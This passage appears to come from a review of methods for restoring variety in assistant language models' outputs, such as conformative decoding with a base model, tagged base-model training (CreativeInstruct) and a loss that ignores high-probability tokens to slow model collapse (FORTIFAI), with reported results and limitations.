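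The strategies come from the model's own idea of how to approach a problem. If the model knows that curtains can cut a heating bill but seldom suggests them, asking for ten ways to cut the bill might get it to mention them. Asking for more ideas can't produce an approach the model doesn't know, and its ten ideas may not match the ten that people would give.

Gurung and colleagues did use human-written stories as a standard. They scored a plan for the next passage by how much it helped a model predict the passage the author actually wrote. Training on varied plans made high-scoring plans more likely, while training on ordinary samples of good plans did not. Human text was still necessary, but only for scoring the plans.

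### Borrowing from the base model

A base model offers a more direct link to human writing. Peeperkorn and colleagues propose conformative decoding, which uses both an assistant and its base model to choose each token. The method keeps the smallest set of the assistant's most likely tokens that holds at least 95% of the probability, then averages the two models' log-probabilities for those tokens.

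The first step protects quality but limits what the base model can restore. Suppose the next word decides the approach, and the assistant gives insulation a probability of 80%, the thermostat 17% and curtains 3%. The first two already make up 97%, so the first step removes curtains even if the base model would suggest them often.

The gains were modest. Variety among stories for the same prompt rose in four of the five models, but not in Llama 3.1 8B. Recall of the human stories rose in all five, which is better evidence that the outputs moved back towards human variety than a count of differences. Part of that variety came from the prompts, because each contained the first 20 tokens of a human story. The method also requires running two models at once.

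*CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) avoids that running cost by training one model to imitate such a combination. The researchers generated 12,000 texts in which the base model supplied most of the hard-to-predict words and the assistant supplied the rest, with special tags marking the base model's passages. After training on these texts, the assistant inserted the tags itself and wrote more freely between them.

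Human raters found its stories more creative than the original assistant's in 70.3% of comparisons. However, a model judge rated the stories less relevant to the prompt for all five models tested. For Llama 3.1 8B, the score fell from 3.99 to 3.39 out of 5. Some of the added variety may therefore come from not following part of the prompt.

Sahu and colleagues' experiment also provides some evidence that labelling text by its source helps. When they trained on the same texts without tags, coherence was lower in all five models, falling from 3.82 to 2.98 in one of them. A model might learn from labelled human answers without adopting their faults everywhere, but this experiment labelled base-model text rather than human answers.

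Neither method needs new demonstrations, but both rely on the human text in the base model's pretraining data. Companies also don't always release their base models, so Sahu and colleagues had to train one of their five assistants on text from an older model family.

### Ignoring what the model already expects

In *FORTIFAI*, Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) try to slow collapse by changing the loss. They found that a model gives much higher probabilities to tokens in its own text than to tokens in text it hasn't seen. Their loss therefore ignores any token the model already gives more than a set probability, such as 90%. The remaining tokens, including rare ones, then have more influence.

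The researchers tested this over six rounds. In each round, the latest model rewrote all the earlier training text and the researchers added a new block of human text. The human share fell from 100% in the first round to about 15% in the last. With the new loss, models could be trained on more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before their performance collapsed.

The tests mainly measured knowledge and reasoning, so they don't show whether answers to the same prompt became more varied. The method also depends on new human text in every round, and a threshold set too low can produce variety that was never in the data. In a simulation with a bell curve, a threshold of 0.85 slowed the loss of variance, but at 0.80 the variance could grow without limit.

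This loss conflicts with Wu and colleagues' remedy for forgetting, which skips tokens that the model gives a low probability. If a human answer contains the word "curtains" and the model gives it a probability of 3%, the loss in *FORTIFAI* trains on that word, while Wu and colleagues' method skips it. A developer who skips such tokens to protect the model's other skills may therefore discard the part of a weak human answer that made it worth keeping.
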